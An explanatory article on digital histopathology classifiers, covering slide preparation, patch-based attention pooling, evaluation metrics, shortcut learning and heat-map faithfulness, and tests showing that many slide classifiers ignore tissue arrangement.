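# Right answers for the wrong reasons: spatial context and domain constraints in pathology image classifiers

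## How pathologists and image classifiers read tissue

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease from thin slices of tissue viewed under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan their slides, and researchers have trained neural networks on the scans to do parts of a pathologist's work, such as finding a tumour, grading it or naming its type. Quinn, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *World Health Organization classification of tumours of the breast 6th edition 2026*, mention commercial tools that detect invasive cancer, count dividing cells and find metastases in lymph nodes, though no single tool yet helps with every element of a breast pathology report.

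A pathology image classifier takes an image of tissue and returns a label. The label can be correct even when the network did not use the surrounding tissue, or spatial context, that a pathologist would rely on to reach the same label. How this can happen depends largely on how the tissue is prepared and processed before its image reaches the network, and on how the image itself is processed.

### From biopsy to whole-slide image

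A specimen arrives as a biopsy, usually a small piece of a lesion, or as a resection, the whole lesion removed by a surgeon. Tissue degrades once it loses its blood supply, so the laboratory puts it in a formaldehyde solution, which links proteins to one another and holds the cells in place. A pathologist then examines the specimen by eye and chooses which pieces to process further. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the laboratory for computer scientists, points out that nobody samples an entire lung or colon.

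Technicians remove water from the chosen pieces with alcohol and xylene, soak them in paraffin wax and set them in a block. The orientation of a piece in its block determines the plane of every later image, and a badly oriented structure may show up poorly or not at all. Technicians use a microtome, a precision slicer, to cut sections 2 to 5 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) thick. They float these on water and lift them onto glass, occasionally picking up a stray fragment of another specimen. The sections are almost transparent until haematoxylin and eosin, the routine pair of dyes, turn the nuclei blue-purple and the rest of the cell and the fibres around it pink. Each section is a flat cut through a three-dimensional structure, so it preserves the arrangement of tissue within the plane but not what lay above or below.

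A scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image. Magnification (20×, 40×) describes the optics, but the detail in the file also depends on how much tissue each pixel covers. Two scanners at 40× can produce images at 0.5 and 0.25 µm per pixel. A large sample at 40× can exceed 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, or ten billion in total. The file stores the full-resolution image and a series of smaller copies, together called a pyramid, so that a viewer can zoom in and out.

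### From architecture to cells

Before looking at the slide, a pathologist checks the patient's history and what the specimen is supposed to be, because some diseases look the same under the microscope and differ only in their clinical setting. The pathologist then starts at 2× or 4× magnification to see the overall architecture, such as whether the lesion has a smooth or an infiltrating edge, where tissue has died, and where cells crowd together. At 20× or 40×, the pathologist can judge individual nuclei, dividing cells, and types of inflammatory cell.

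In practice, pathologists follow this order only loosely. In *PathoGaze1.0*, Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements, panning and zooming of 11 pathologists across 397 images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The pathologists zoomed in and out frequently, and the wide view helped them choose the next region. One participant located a region of interest in seven views without high magnification. Another went through 135 views of a slide whose metastasis measured 0.28 mm and still gave the wrong diagnosis. A screen shows only a small part of such an image at a useful scale, so a pathologist can also make a "navigation error" by never bringing the tumour into view, or by viewing it only at a magnification too low to reveal it.

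### Three diagnoses that depend on surroundings

Breast ducts are lined with epithelial cells, which are surrounded by a single continuous layer of myoepithelial cells. The myoepithelial cells secrete the basement membrane, a thin sheet between the duct and the supporting tissue, or stroma. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), malignant cells multiply but remain inside the duct, whereas in invasive carcinoma they have broken through the myoepithelial layer and basement membrane into the stroma. *Discriminating the earliest stages of mammary carcinoma using myoepithelial and proliferative markers* explains that pathologists look for an intact myoepithelial layer to help tell the two apart. A close-up of the malignant cells alone may not be enough for a diagnosis, because it depends on where the cells are relative to these layers.

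Checking the boundary does not settle every case either. Some lesions look entirely like DCIS, yet no stain reveals any myoepithelial cells around them. Quinn and colleagues describe the classification of these lesions as unresolved, and advise against diagnosing invasion, even when the basement membrane is missing too, unless the tissue also shows a recognisable invasive pattern. Plugs of tumour inside lymph vessels can be mistaken for DCIS because they can have similarly neat outlines. Pathologists tell them apart partly by clues outside the plugs, namely their haphazard distribution and the absence of any reaction in the nearby stroma.

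Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands. The pathologist Donald Gleason graded tumours in treatment trials that a US veterans' research group designed in 1966, and the tumours' growth patterns turned out to matter more for prognosis than the number of dividing cells or the appearance of individual cells. *Current grading of prostate cancer* (Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders, 2025) describes the patterns now in use. Pattern 3 consists of separate, well-formed glands. In pattern 4 the glands are poorly formed, fused or cribriform, meaning that they form a continuous mass of cells with several openings and no stroma in between. In pattern 5 the glands have mostly gone, leaving single cells, cords or solid fields.

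On a biopsy, the Gleason score adds the most common pattern to the highest one, so the grade depends on both gland structure and the proportion of each pattern. A small area of tissue can change the treatment. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders give the example of a biopsy with 96% pattern 3 and 4% poorly formed cords. If the pathologist reads the cords as pattern 4, the score is 3 + 4 = 7 and the patient may qualify for surveillance. If the pathologist reads them as pattern 5, the score is 3 + 5 = 8, which calls for active treatment. Such readings vary between pathologists. In a study cited by *4D pathology*, 337 European pathologists reached only 56% agreement on the Gleason score.

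Pathologists distinguish ductal from lobular breast cancer by whether the tumour cells hold together. Lobular carcinoma accounts for up to 15% of invasive breast cancers. Its cells typically lack E-cadherin, a protein that binds neighbouring epithelial cells, and in the classic form they lie singly or in single file, sometimes in rings around normal ducts. Ductal carcinoma, now officially called invasive carcinoma of no special type, tends to grow in cohesive groups and glands. One lobular pattern, the trabecular, forms rows two or three cells thick. Zhang and Peng (2025), in *Unique Molecular Alteration of Lobular Breast Cancer*, report that pathologists disagree about it more often than about any other common pattern. They also report that in two large clinical trials, central reviewers and local laboratories agreed on a lobular diagnosis in only about 60% and 66% of cases. A stain for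 E-cadherin helps, but up to 23.5% of lobular cancers stain abnormally instead of not at all. The distinction currently makes no major difference to treatment, but disagreement over it makes the labels used to train classifiers uncertain.

Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, call Gleason grading and the ductal–lobular distinction "spatial statements". The distances involved vary considerably. Single-file growth is visible within a few cell widths. In contrast, atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH), a breast lesion short of cancer, shares its cell features and architecture with low-grade DCIS. According to Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, pathologists distinguish the two by extent, about 2 mm or two duct spaces, which they have to measure across the slide.

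### From patches to a slide label

A whole-slide image is too large for an ordinary network to process at once, so software masks out the empty glass and cuts the tissue into small squares called patches, or tiles. *From Patches to Patients* (Boutaj, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) used this standard method to compare 19 networks, with patches 224, 256 or 512 pixels wide at 20× magnification. The slides averaged about 9,900 patches each.

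Cutting the slide into patches limits how much tissue the network can see directly at once. At 0.5 µm per pixel, a 224-pixel patch is 112 µm wide. The patch preserves the arrangement of the tissue inside it, so a file of lobular cells or a small gland may remain whole. A large cribriform field, which by one definition exceeds 0.25 mm, is more than two patches wide, and the 2 mm threshold that separates ADH from low-grade DCIS spans about 18. The edge of a patch can also separate a tumour from the duct wall that would show whether it is invasive. The software can store each patch's coordinates, but the patch itself doesn't show the surrounding tissue. If all patches come from one magnification, the network also lacks the pathologist's low-power view. Dammak and colleagues list this loss of context as a known drawback of dividing the slide into patches.

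An encoder then turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its appearance. Li and Su, for instance, used an encoder called UNI that produces 1,024 numbers per patch. The large general-purpose encoders, known as pathology foundation models, learn from enormous collections of unlabelled patches. Bertolaccini, Chiari and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* that one of them, Prov-GigaPath, was trained on more than 1.3 billion patches from 171,189 slides. Researchers usually leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small network on top of it. This network receives the embeddings rather than the pixels, so it can use the arrangement of cells within a patch only to the extent that the encoder learned to capture it.

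The final result depends heavily on the quality of this local summary. Boutaj and colleagues ranked 19 encoders on single-patch tasks and again on whole-slide tasks, and the two rankings were similar. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.93 when they averaged the patch embeddings and 0.81 when they used attention pooling. The best encoders overlapped less for tasks about immune cells, and the researchers suggest this may be because these tasks depend more on tissue architecture.

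The next step depends on the labels. If pathologists have outlined regions by hand, the network can learn to label each patch, and software can assemble the patch labels into a map of the slide. The map shows a human reader the layout, even though each label came from one patch alone. However, outlining takes a lot of expert time, and most archives hold only one diagnosis per slide or patient.

Multiple instance learning trains on only that single label. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) treats the patches as a "bag" of instances with no order and no dependence on one another. In the simplest case, the bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, but the label doesn't identify which one. A slide label can also omit much of what is on the slide. In BRACS, a public collection of 547 breast slides, the label gives only the most severe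 lesion that experts marked. Hernandez and colleagues found that only 39% of the slides with marked ADH were labeled ADH. The rest were labeled with a more severe lesion.

To get from thousands of embeddings to one answer, the network has to combine them. Attention pooling, the method that Ilse and colleagues proposed, does so with a learned weighted average. If $h_k$ is the embedding of patch $k$ and the slide has $K$ patches, the slide embedding $z$ is

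$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)}$$

The network learns the matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ in training and uses them to turn each embedding into a single score. The function tanh limits the intermediate values to between −1 and 1. The exponentials make the weights $a_k$ positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. If three patches score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the other two share the remaining 0.21.

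A patch's score depends only on its own embedding, and the other patches enter only through the denominator. The calculation doesn't use coordinates, so $z$ reflects which kinds of tissue the slide contains and in what proportions. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025) proves that $z$ stays the same if the patches swap positions.

Software can still use the stored coordinates to display the attention weights on the slide as a heat map. Such maps call for some caution because readers often take them as showing the evidence. On the BRACS slides, Hernandez and colleagues found that patches from the relevant lesion generally received higher weights than the rest. Yet in 60–73% of the slides with an atypical label, none of the 16 patches with the highest weights lay inside the lesion, which typically covered only 0.17% of the slide.

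A final layer converts the slide embedding into a probability for each possible label. Hernandez and colleagues' network has a separate attention branch for each of its seven labels, which range from normal tissue to invasive carcinoma. The output no longer includes any positions on the slide.

Some newer systems work more like a pathologist. Vision-language models, which take images and produce text, can answer questions about chosen regions, and software agents can select where to zoom. In *PathStream*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave the navigation to the pathologist. They recorded five pathologists reading 1,791 slides and trained a model to describe each new view as it appears, then combine the views and descriptions into a diagnosis. However, patches and pooling are still the usual method for slide-level labels.

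### Precision, recall and AUC

The usual measures of a classifier depend only on its outputs and the reference labels, not on which tissue produced those outputs. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 slides, 100 of which contain cancer, and flags every slide whose score passes a threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 90 | 810 | 900 |

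Recall is the share of cancers that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged slides that contain cancer, here 80 of 170, or 0.47. Precision depends heavily on how common the disease is. With 10 cancers among the 1,000 slides instead of 100, and the same error rates, the classifier would flag 8 cancers and 99 cancer-free slides, so precision would drop to 8 of 107, or 0.07, while recall would stay at 0.80. Many papers combine the two into the F1 score, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.59 for the table.

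The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random slide with cancer scores higher than a random slide without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the example, it covers all 90,000 possible pairs of one cancer slide and one cancer-free slide. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a hospital cannot tell from it how many cases the classifier will miss. Bertolaccini and colleagues, writing about lung nodules, argue that the choice of threshold matters more than a small difference in AUC, since a missed cancer delays diagnosis and a false alarm can lead to surgery.

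A good average score can also hide poor performance on one category. The classifiers that Hernandez and colleagues tested reached an average AUC of 0.86–0.88 across benign, atypical and malignant slides, in line with published results. But the classifiers' F1 score was 0.40–0.43 for atypical slides and 0.15–0.23 for ADH alone.

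## What it means to be right for the wrong reasons

Suppose a pathologist labels a patch of malignant breast cells invasive because the cells lie outside the duct's myoepithelial layer, and a network also outputs "invasive". If the network would give the same output for the same cells inside an intact duct, its answer for the original patch is correct but did not depend on the cells' position.

A classifier is right for the wrong reasons when its label is correct but its output does not depend on the evidence that makes the label correct. "Depends on" is a claim about what would happen if the evidence were different. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label for image $x$ and $y$ the correct label. Let $x'$ be the same image with the evidence altered so that the correct label becomes $y'$. The failure is then

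$$f(x) = y \quad \text{but} \quad f(x') = y \neq y'.$$

A companion test changes something that is not evidence, such as the shade of the stain. The correct label stays the same, so the classifier's output should too.

Both tests have complications. Most classifiers output a probability, which may fall from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the label, so dependence is a matter of degree. Features can also be redundant. If either of two features is enough for the label, removing one may change nothing, even if the classifier uses both. A tester has to remove redundant features together before concluding that they play no part.

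### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

The best-known test of this kind involved a horse called Hans, who answered sums and questions about the calendar by tapping a hoof in Berlin in the early 1900s. In 1904 a commission of 13 people found no trickery. Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see, and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 when nobody present did. For sums, he was right in 29 of 31 tests and 3 of 31, respectively. With large blinders on, he answered 89% of questions correctly if he could still see the questioner and 6% if he could not.

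The cue was tiny movements of the questioner's head. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward after asking, then jerked their heads up slightly when the taps reached the right number. A questioner who made these movements on purpose could get any answer they wanted.

The first blinders used on Hans were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had peered around them. He got 72% of those 39 right. Anyone who counted them as tests in which he couldn't see the questioner would have found that he was right about half the time without sight, and might have concluded that he needed no visual cue. Researchers who hide tissue from a network risk the same mistake if they leave part of the evidence visible.

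Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar case in a collection of 9,963 photographs. A deep neural network and an older type of classifier both scored well on categories such as horses and cars. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in a corner, which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's "horse" output but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

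The most famous example in machine learning is a classifier deliberately built to separate huskies from wolves by the snow. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes training it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. To test whether people would notice, the researchers showed 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

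In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped such cases under the term "shortcuts", which they defined as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by where they appeared in the picture. Test images drawn in the same way as the training images could not reveal this, because location predicted the shape there too. Performance fell to chance only when the researchers moved the shapes.

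*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines the term differently. It calls a correlation between an image feature and the label spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the task as its designers intend it. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation, even a perfect one. This definition fits pathology better because a classifier can take a shortcut without making any errors on the available slides. However, someone has to decide which features are relevant, and in pathology that can be contentious.

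### What a heat map leaves open

Highlighted pictures helped students see the flaw in the husky classifier, and a heat map first led Lapuschkin and colleagues to suspect that a classifier was relying on the source tag. Heat maps are useful for identifying features that a classifier may be wrongly relying on, but a map that highlights sensible tissue doesn't prove that the classifier used that tissue sensibly.

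One problem is that the map may not show what drives the output. *ReaMIL* (2026) points out that attention scores may not reflect causal importance, that highly weighted patches can be redundant, and that low-weight patches may still be enough to predict the label. *CAR-MIL* (2026) adds that attention can be high in regions that are only spuriously correlated with the label. Other maps, such as Grad-CAM, use gradients to estimate how strongly each region influences the output. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), this signal is also correlational and varies with the scanner, stain and institution.

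Researchers can check a map by changing the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes the two standard procedures. Deletion removes regions from the image in order of their supposed importance, starting with the most important. Insertion starts with an empty image and restores the regions in the same order. If the map is accurate, the model's confidence should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

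*Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) applied deletion and insertion tests to Grad-CAM maps of colorectal tissue. For the weakest of four models, the area under the confidence curve was 0.68 during deletion, where lower is better, and 0.41 during insertion, where higher is better. The paper concludes that this model relied only partly on the regions its map highlighted. The test used just ten patches, too few to characterize the model in general, but it illustrates how a map can highlight regions that have limited influence on the model's prediction.

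Innani and colleagues warn that deleting tissue by covering it with black or a solid colour creates something that never occurs on a slide. If the classifier's output then changes, the cause may be the missing tissue or the unnatural square that replaced it.

Even an accurate map shows only where the influential pixels are. If it highlights a tumour, the network may be responding to the shape of the glands, the size of the nuclei or the shade of the dye. Innani and colleagues therefore distinguish "causal validity", which means that changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, from "causability", which means that the explanation helps a pathologist and agrees with established knowledge. A map of the snow behind a husky could be causally valid even though snow is not a sensible way to identify a husky, and a map of well-formed cribriform glands could convince a pathologist even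 if the network hardly used them.

People also miss things when they look through maps one at a time. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' study, the deep network that passed the source-tag test recognised some aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the edges of the picture, which was mostly plain sky blue. Nobody had spotted this by inspecting the maps for all 20 categories. The researchers found it when software grouped the maps by similarity, and confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output.

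### An explanation as a testable hypothesis

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that a Grad-CAM image is a measurement and not yet an explanation. They compare it to the first microscope images of mitochondria, which looked like striped jellybeans and did not show that these structures produce energy. They define an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language about what the model does, which should predict the model's output on new images.

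They set three criteria for a good explanation. It must be open to criticism, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. It must be hard to vary, meaning that changing its details spoils its predictions. And its standing must not depend on who proposed it. Their example is the hypothesis that a classifier that appears to separate cows from camels really separates meadows from deserts. Pictures of cows in deserts can test this hypothesis, and replacing "meadow" with "airplane" would spoil its predictions. An explanation can therefore be good even when the reason it describes is bad.

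Schirris and colleagues tried this on an existing model that estimates colorectal cancer patients' risk from tissue patches. Earlier analyses suggested that the model gives higher scores to poorly differentiated tumour, tumour invading fat and aggressive-looking boundaries between tumour and stroma, and lower scores to well-differentiated tissue and organised immune infiltration. The researchers then moved a patch in steps across a slide to gradually include one of these features, and tracked how the score changed.

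In the examples the researchers show, two of three predictions failed. The score rose when the patch included healthy glands, although the explanation implied it should fall, and the researchers often found very high scores for glands elsewhere. The score also rose when the patch included lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, although many other regions with lymphocytes scored low. The prediction about fat was correct, as the score increased from 6 to 11 when fat cells mingling with tumour entered the patch. The researchers describe this result as highly consistent.

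Sliding the patch keeps every image real tissue, but each step both adds tissue at one edge and drops it from the opposite edge. The method is therefore good at producing counterexamples but weaker at showing which feature caused a change in the classifier's output.

To compare explanations in bulk, the researchers had GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, describe 132 patches and then use each explanation to guess whether the risk model had scored a patch high or low. The table gives the AUC of those guesses.

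| Explanation | All 132 patches | 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels score high, cows low | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lymphocytes score high, tumour low | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour scores high, lymphocytes low | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The test distinguished sensible explanations from nonsensical ones, and reversing an explanation reversed its result. However, the test could not distinguish the detailed explanation from a one-line version. By the researchers' own standard, this is a problem for the detailed explanation, because most of its content could be removed without making it less predictive. They suspect that sorting patches into only "high" and "low" was too coarse for the extra detail to help.

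### Four wrong reasons and an unrecognised right one

Showing that an output does not depend on the proper evidence does not establish what it depends on instead. There are at least four possibilities, and they call for different tests and remedies.

A classifier can be right for the wrong reasons when it never receives the context a diagnosis depends on, or receives it but does not use it. For instance, a network that labels single patches cannot measure a lesion's extent, which separates atypical ductal hyperplasia from low-grade DCIS. If it correctly outputs "DCIS", it does so for some other reason, perhaps only because DCIS was more common in its training data. A network that receives the position of every patch may still ignore the positions. Researchers can check this by shuffling the coordinates and seeing whether the output changes.

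**Surroundings in place of the lesion.** Here the classifier has context and relies on it too much. Suppose that most examples of DCIS in a training set lie beside invasive tumour. A network could learn to label a duct "DCIS" from its neighbours, and would still do so if the duct contained only normal cells. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026), a study of agricultural photographs, cites earlier reports of classifiers that beat chance on cancer pathology images using only background or context. Such results show that the background contains information about the label, but not that a network given the whole image relies on it. Testing that requires altering the lesion while leaving the background unchanged.

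**A correlated biological trait.** A network trained to predict a gene mutation might recognise high-grade tumours instead, if these carry the mutation more often. The network responds to real biology in the right part of the slide, so a heat map would look fine, but the network would misclassify a high-grade tumour without the mutation. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls such correlations "world-induced" because they exist in nature and not just in the dataset. They often arise from a third variable. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, show this in a diagram where a confounder affects two properties and both affect the image, so a model can predict one property from signs of the other. In their experiments, which included chest X-rays with the patient's sex as the confounder, models' reliance on the shortcut depended on the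 strength of the correlation in the training data.

Hospitals differ in their dyes, scanners and patients, so if one hospital contributes most of the cancers in a dataset, a network can label a slide by recognising the hospital. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls such a correlation "sampling-induced" because it comes from how people collected the data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that identified hospitals almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. In pathology, Schirris and colleagues cite work in which patterns specific to a medical centre predicted survival, and other work in which foundation models had memorised the centre. Hospital-specific cues usually stop being useful on slides from a new hospital. Testing a classifier at a second hospital is therefore better at catching reliance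 on these cues than reliance on a biological correlation, which may hold there too.

Several of these can affect the same classifier, and even the same prediction. For example, a hospital that specialises in advanced cancer will contribute slides that have its own staining and more often show high-grade tumours.

**A valid cue that pathologists have not yet recognised** can look like any of the four, because the output depends on something no pathologist would mention and ignores part of what they would. Geirhos and colleagues note that following the human decision rule isn't always the aim, since in medicine people may want to improve on human performance.

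Whether such a cue can be a right reason depends largely on what the label is. A Gleason pattern is defined by the shape of the glands, so an unfamiliar texture might predict the pattern extremely well but could not make the label correct. A survival label, however, records what happened to the patient. No definition lists the evidence for it, so a new sign can be as legitimate as an old one.

The fat beside the tumour in Schirris and colleagues' experiment may be an unrecognised cue, but it is not a clean example. Pathologists already consider whether colorectal cancer has grown into the surrounding fat, so the network may have found a known sign in a new form. The sliding patches showed that the score responded to the fat, but not why fat and risk go together. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the link persists among patients from the same hospital with the same tumour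 stage and grade, and preferably whether there is a biological mechanism. Until then, calling the fat an unrecognised cue is also a hypothesis, and anyone who wants to defend a classifier has a reason to favour it.

### Three hard cases

A small patch can contain useful context even when it shows no duct wall. Suppose the stroma between its malignant cells has the scarred, inflamed look that often accompanies invasion nearby. A network that outputs "invasive" because of this stroma has not located the cells relative to the duct, but it has used the surrounding tissue, which pathologists also consider.

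Whether this is a wrong reason depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts* makes the same point with a bird's habitat, which is irrelevant to classifying the bird by its body but relevant to classifying it by where it lives. The stroma is indirect but legitimate evidence if the label records whether the specimen contains invasive cancer. It can mislead if the label records whether a particular nest of cells is invasive, because a duct that still contains its DCIS may lie next to an invasive focus. The decisive test for the second label would keep the stroma unchanged and place the cells inside an intact duct.

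There is a related point about whole slides. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis*, show that appearance alone can predict a label accurately even when position would add information. Let $B$ be a slide's patch embeddings without their positions, $X$ the embeddings with their positions, and $Y$ the label. The information that position adds is

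$$I(Y; X \mid B) = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label. This can be greater than zero without a single error being avoidable. For instance, the kinds of tissue on a group of slides might imply an 80% chance of invasion. Their arrangement might raise this to 95% on some slides and lower it to 60% on others. "Invasive" is the best guess in every case, so a classifier that ignores arrangement makes no extra mistakes. What it loses is the ability to tell the safe calls from the doubtful ones.

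Some labels depend only on the tissue's composition. If the task is to estimate what fraction of the tissue on a slide is tumour, rearranging the patches does not change the correct answer and should not change the output. Li and Su accept that a model with no access to order may be the right tool for such tasks, and Li and colleagues reserve the term "spatial blindness" for tasks in which the neighbourhood matters. Ignoring a change is a fault only if the change affects the label. A classifier could still estimate the tumour fraction for the wrong reason, for example from a stain that happens to be darker at a hospital with larger tumours.

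The last case concerns people. In *PatchSorter*, Walker, Talawalla and colleagues (2023) compared two programs that pathologists use to label objects on slides. Quick Reviewer presents objects one at a time and, in these comparisons, showed the region around them. PatchSorter groups small patches that look alike so that the pathologist can label many at once. The two sets of labels agreed for 93% to 97% of objects, depending on the task.

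Agreement was lowest for tumour buds (clusters of fewer than five cancer cells) in lung cancer. In the disagreements that the researchers show, the pathologist had chosen "unsure" in Quick Reviewer and "absent" in PatchSorter. The researchers learned in discussion afterwards that seeing the region had made the pathologist more doubtful, and that seeing a patch among similar "absent" patches had made "absent" easier to choose. They attribute some disagreements about cell nuclei to labels that depend on context, and others to nuclei that the software had outlined wrongly or to slips during more than nine hours of labelling.

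This comparison did not isolate the effect of context, so it cannot prove that experts, too, give different answers without it. PatchSorter's users could view the surrounding region whenever they wanted, and for tumour buds the program showed them an area four times as wide as the patch the network received. The grouping of similar patches may have influenced them as much as the narrower view. Walker and colleagues were mainly measuring speed. A proper test would show the same pathologist the same objects in the same program, with and without the surrounding tissue and in random order.

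The disagreements suggest how a dataset can lack context before training begins. The network in the tumour bud task received patches 64 pixels wide. If a pathologist decides on a label by looking at the whole region, the reason for the label may lie outside the patch the network has to learn from.

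## Slide classifiers that ignore how tissue is arranged

Attention pooling combines a slide's patches in a learned weighted average that ignores where the patches lie. Networks built on it still grade prostate cancer and separate lobular from ductal breast cancer accurately, although pathologists base both judgements on the arrangement of cells and glands. In May 2026, Li and Su introduced the term "spatial blindness" for cases where a model's output depends only weakly on tissue arrangement in a task where arrangement matters. In November, Li, Su and colleagues tested the idea further and corrected part of it.

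### Two slides with the same patches

Two hypothetical slides are each a strip of the same four patches: two of tumour, one of duct wall and one of stroma. On slide A, the tumour patches lie side by side, followed by the wall and then the stroma. The tumour is still inside the duct, so this is carcinoma in situ. On slide B, the wall lies between the tumour patches. Part of the tumour has crossed the wall, so this is invasive carcinoma.

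| Patch | Place on slide A | Place on slide B | Embedding | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 0) | 2 | 0.534 |
| Tumour 2 | 2 | 3 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.197 |
| Duct wall | 3 | 2 | (0, 4) | 1 | 0.197 |
| Stroma | 4 | 4 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.072 |

The encoder processes each patch separately, so a patch has the same embedding on both slides. (These embeddings have two numbers instead of the usual thousand or so.) The scores and weights therefore match too, since the exponentials of the scores add up to the same total on both slides, $e^2 + e^1 + e^1 + e^0 \approx 13.8$. The network then adds up the weighted embeddings:

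$$z_A = 0.534\,(3,0) + 0.197\,(2,1) + 0.197\,(0,4) + 0.072\,(1,1) = (2.07,\ 1.06)$$

$$z_B = 0.534\,(3,0) + 0.197\,(0,4) + 0.197\,(2,1) + 0.072\,(1,1) = (2.07,\ 1.06)$$

The two sums have the same terms in a different order, so the final layer receives identical numbers and must return the same probability for both slides. Since slide A is in situ and slide B is invasive, the classifier will get one of them wrong, and more training would not help. Mathematicians call a function permutation invariant if reordering its inputs doesn't change its output.

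A classifier can let patches influence one another and still ignore how they are arranged. Self-attention, the mechanism behind transformer networks, updates each patch's embedding using the embeddings of all the others. Swapping two patches swaps their updated embeddings, and the pooled result stays the same. Both *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* and Li and colleagues prove this for self-attention without positional encoding, extra information that marks each patch's place.

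Heat maps can make these classifiers seem to use the arrangement of tissue, because high attention weights often form coherent regions on the slide. In *Deep Spatial Context*, Tomaszewska, Hoang and colleagues (2024) examined attention-pooling networks using a collection of 399 lymph node slides. They predicted each patch's attention score from its own features, then added the features of its neighbours. Adding the neighbours improved the prediction more on slides with tumour than on normal ones, but the largest gains in R², the share of variation explained, were only around 0.04. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks preserve spatial relationships. But the networks had no positional encoding, so rearranging the patches would change neither their scores nor the output. Neighbouring patches receive similar scores because they tend to look alike.

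These classifiers do so well partly because real slides almost never contain exactly the same patches. Stroma near an invasive cancer is altered, and each patch preserves the arrangement of the tissue inside it, so a network can learn a good deal about architecture without knowing where any patch came from.

### Shuffling the coordinates

A network that receives coordinates could distinguish slide A from slide B. PatchGCN, for example, builds a graph that links patches to their neighbours on the slide, and combines the embeddings of linked patches. But a trained network of this kind may not use its graph, and Li and Su proposed a simple test for this. They keep every embedding fixed and randomly reassign the coordinates among the patches. They then rebuild whatever the network derives from the coordinates, such as the graph, and score the slide again without retraining the network. The slide's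 composition stays the same, but nearly every patch has new neighbours.

Reordering the patches in the file without changing their coordinates leaves tumour 2 next to the same tissue, so a graph network should give the same output, and it does. Shuffling the coordinates moves tumour 2 to another part of the slide, and the mathematics of a graph network does not guarantee the same output after that change.

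The tests used public slide collections and embeddings from the encoder UNI. PANDA has 10,616 slides for Gleason grading. The version of BRACS used here has 525 breast slides, labelled benign, atypical or malignant. A set of 1,053 lung slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US archive, is used to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. The table combines May results for the first three models with November results for the last two.

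| Model | Does shuffling change its input? | Change in AUC, BRACS | PANDA | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB-MIL | No | +0.0004 | −0.0004 | +0.0002 |
| DS-MIL | No | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| TransMIL | Possibly not | −0.0025 | −0.0018 | −0.0017 |
| 2DMambaMIL | Yes | −0.0078 | −0.0073 | −0.0032 |
| PatchGCN | Yes | −0.0218 | −0.0147 | −0.0069 |

AB-MIL, the attention-pooling network that Ilse and colleagues introduced, had an AUC on PANDA of 0.9306 before shuffling and 0.9302 after. Li and Su concluded from such results that several strong models, including some with components for modeling context, predict mainly from composition.

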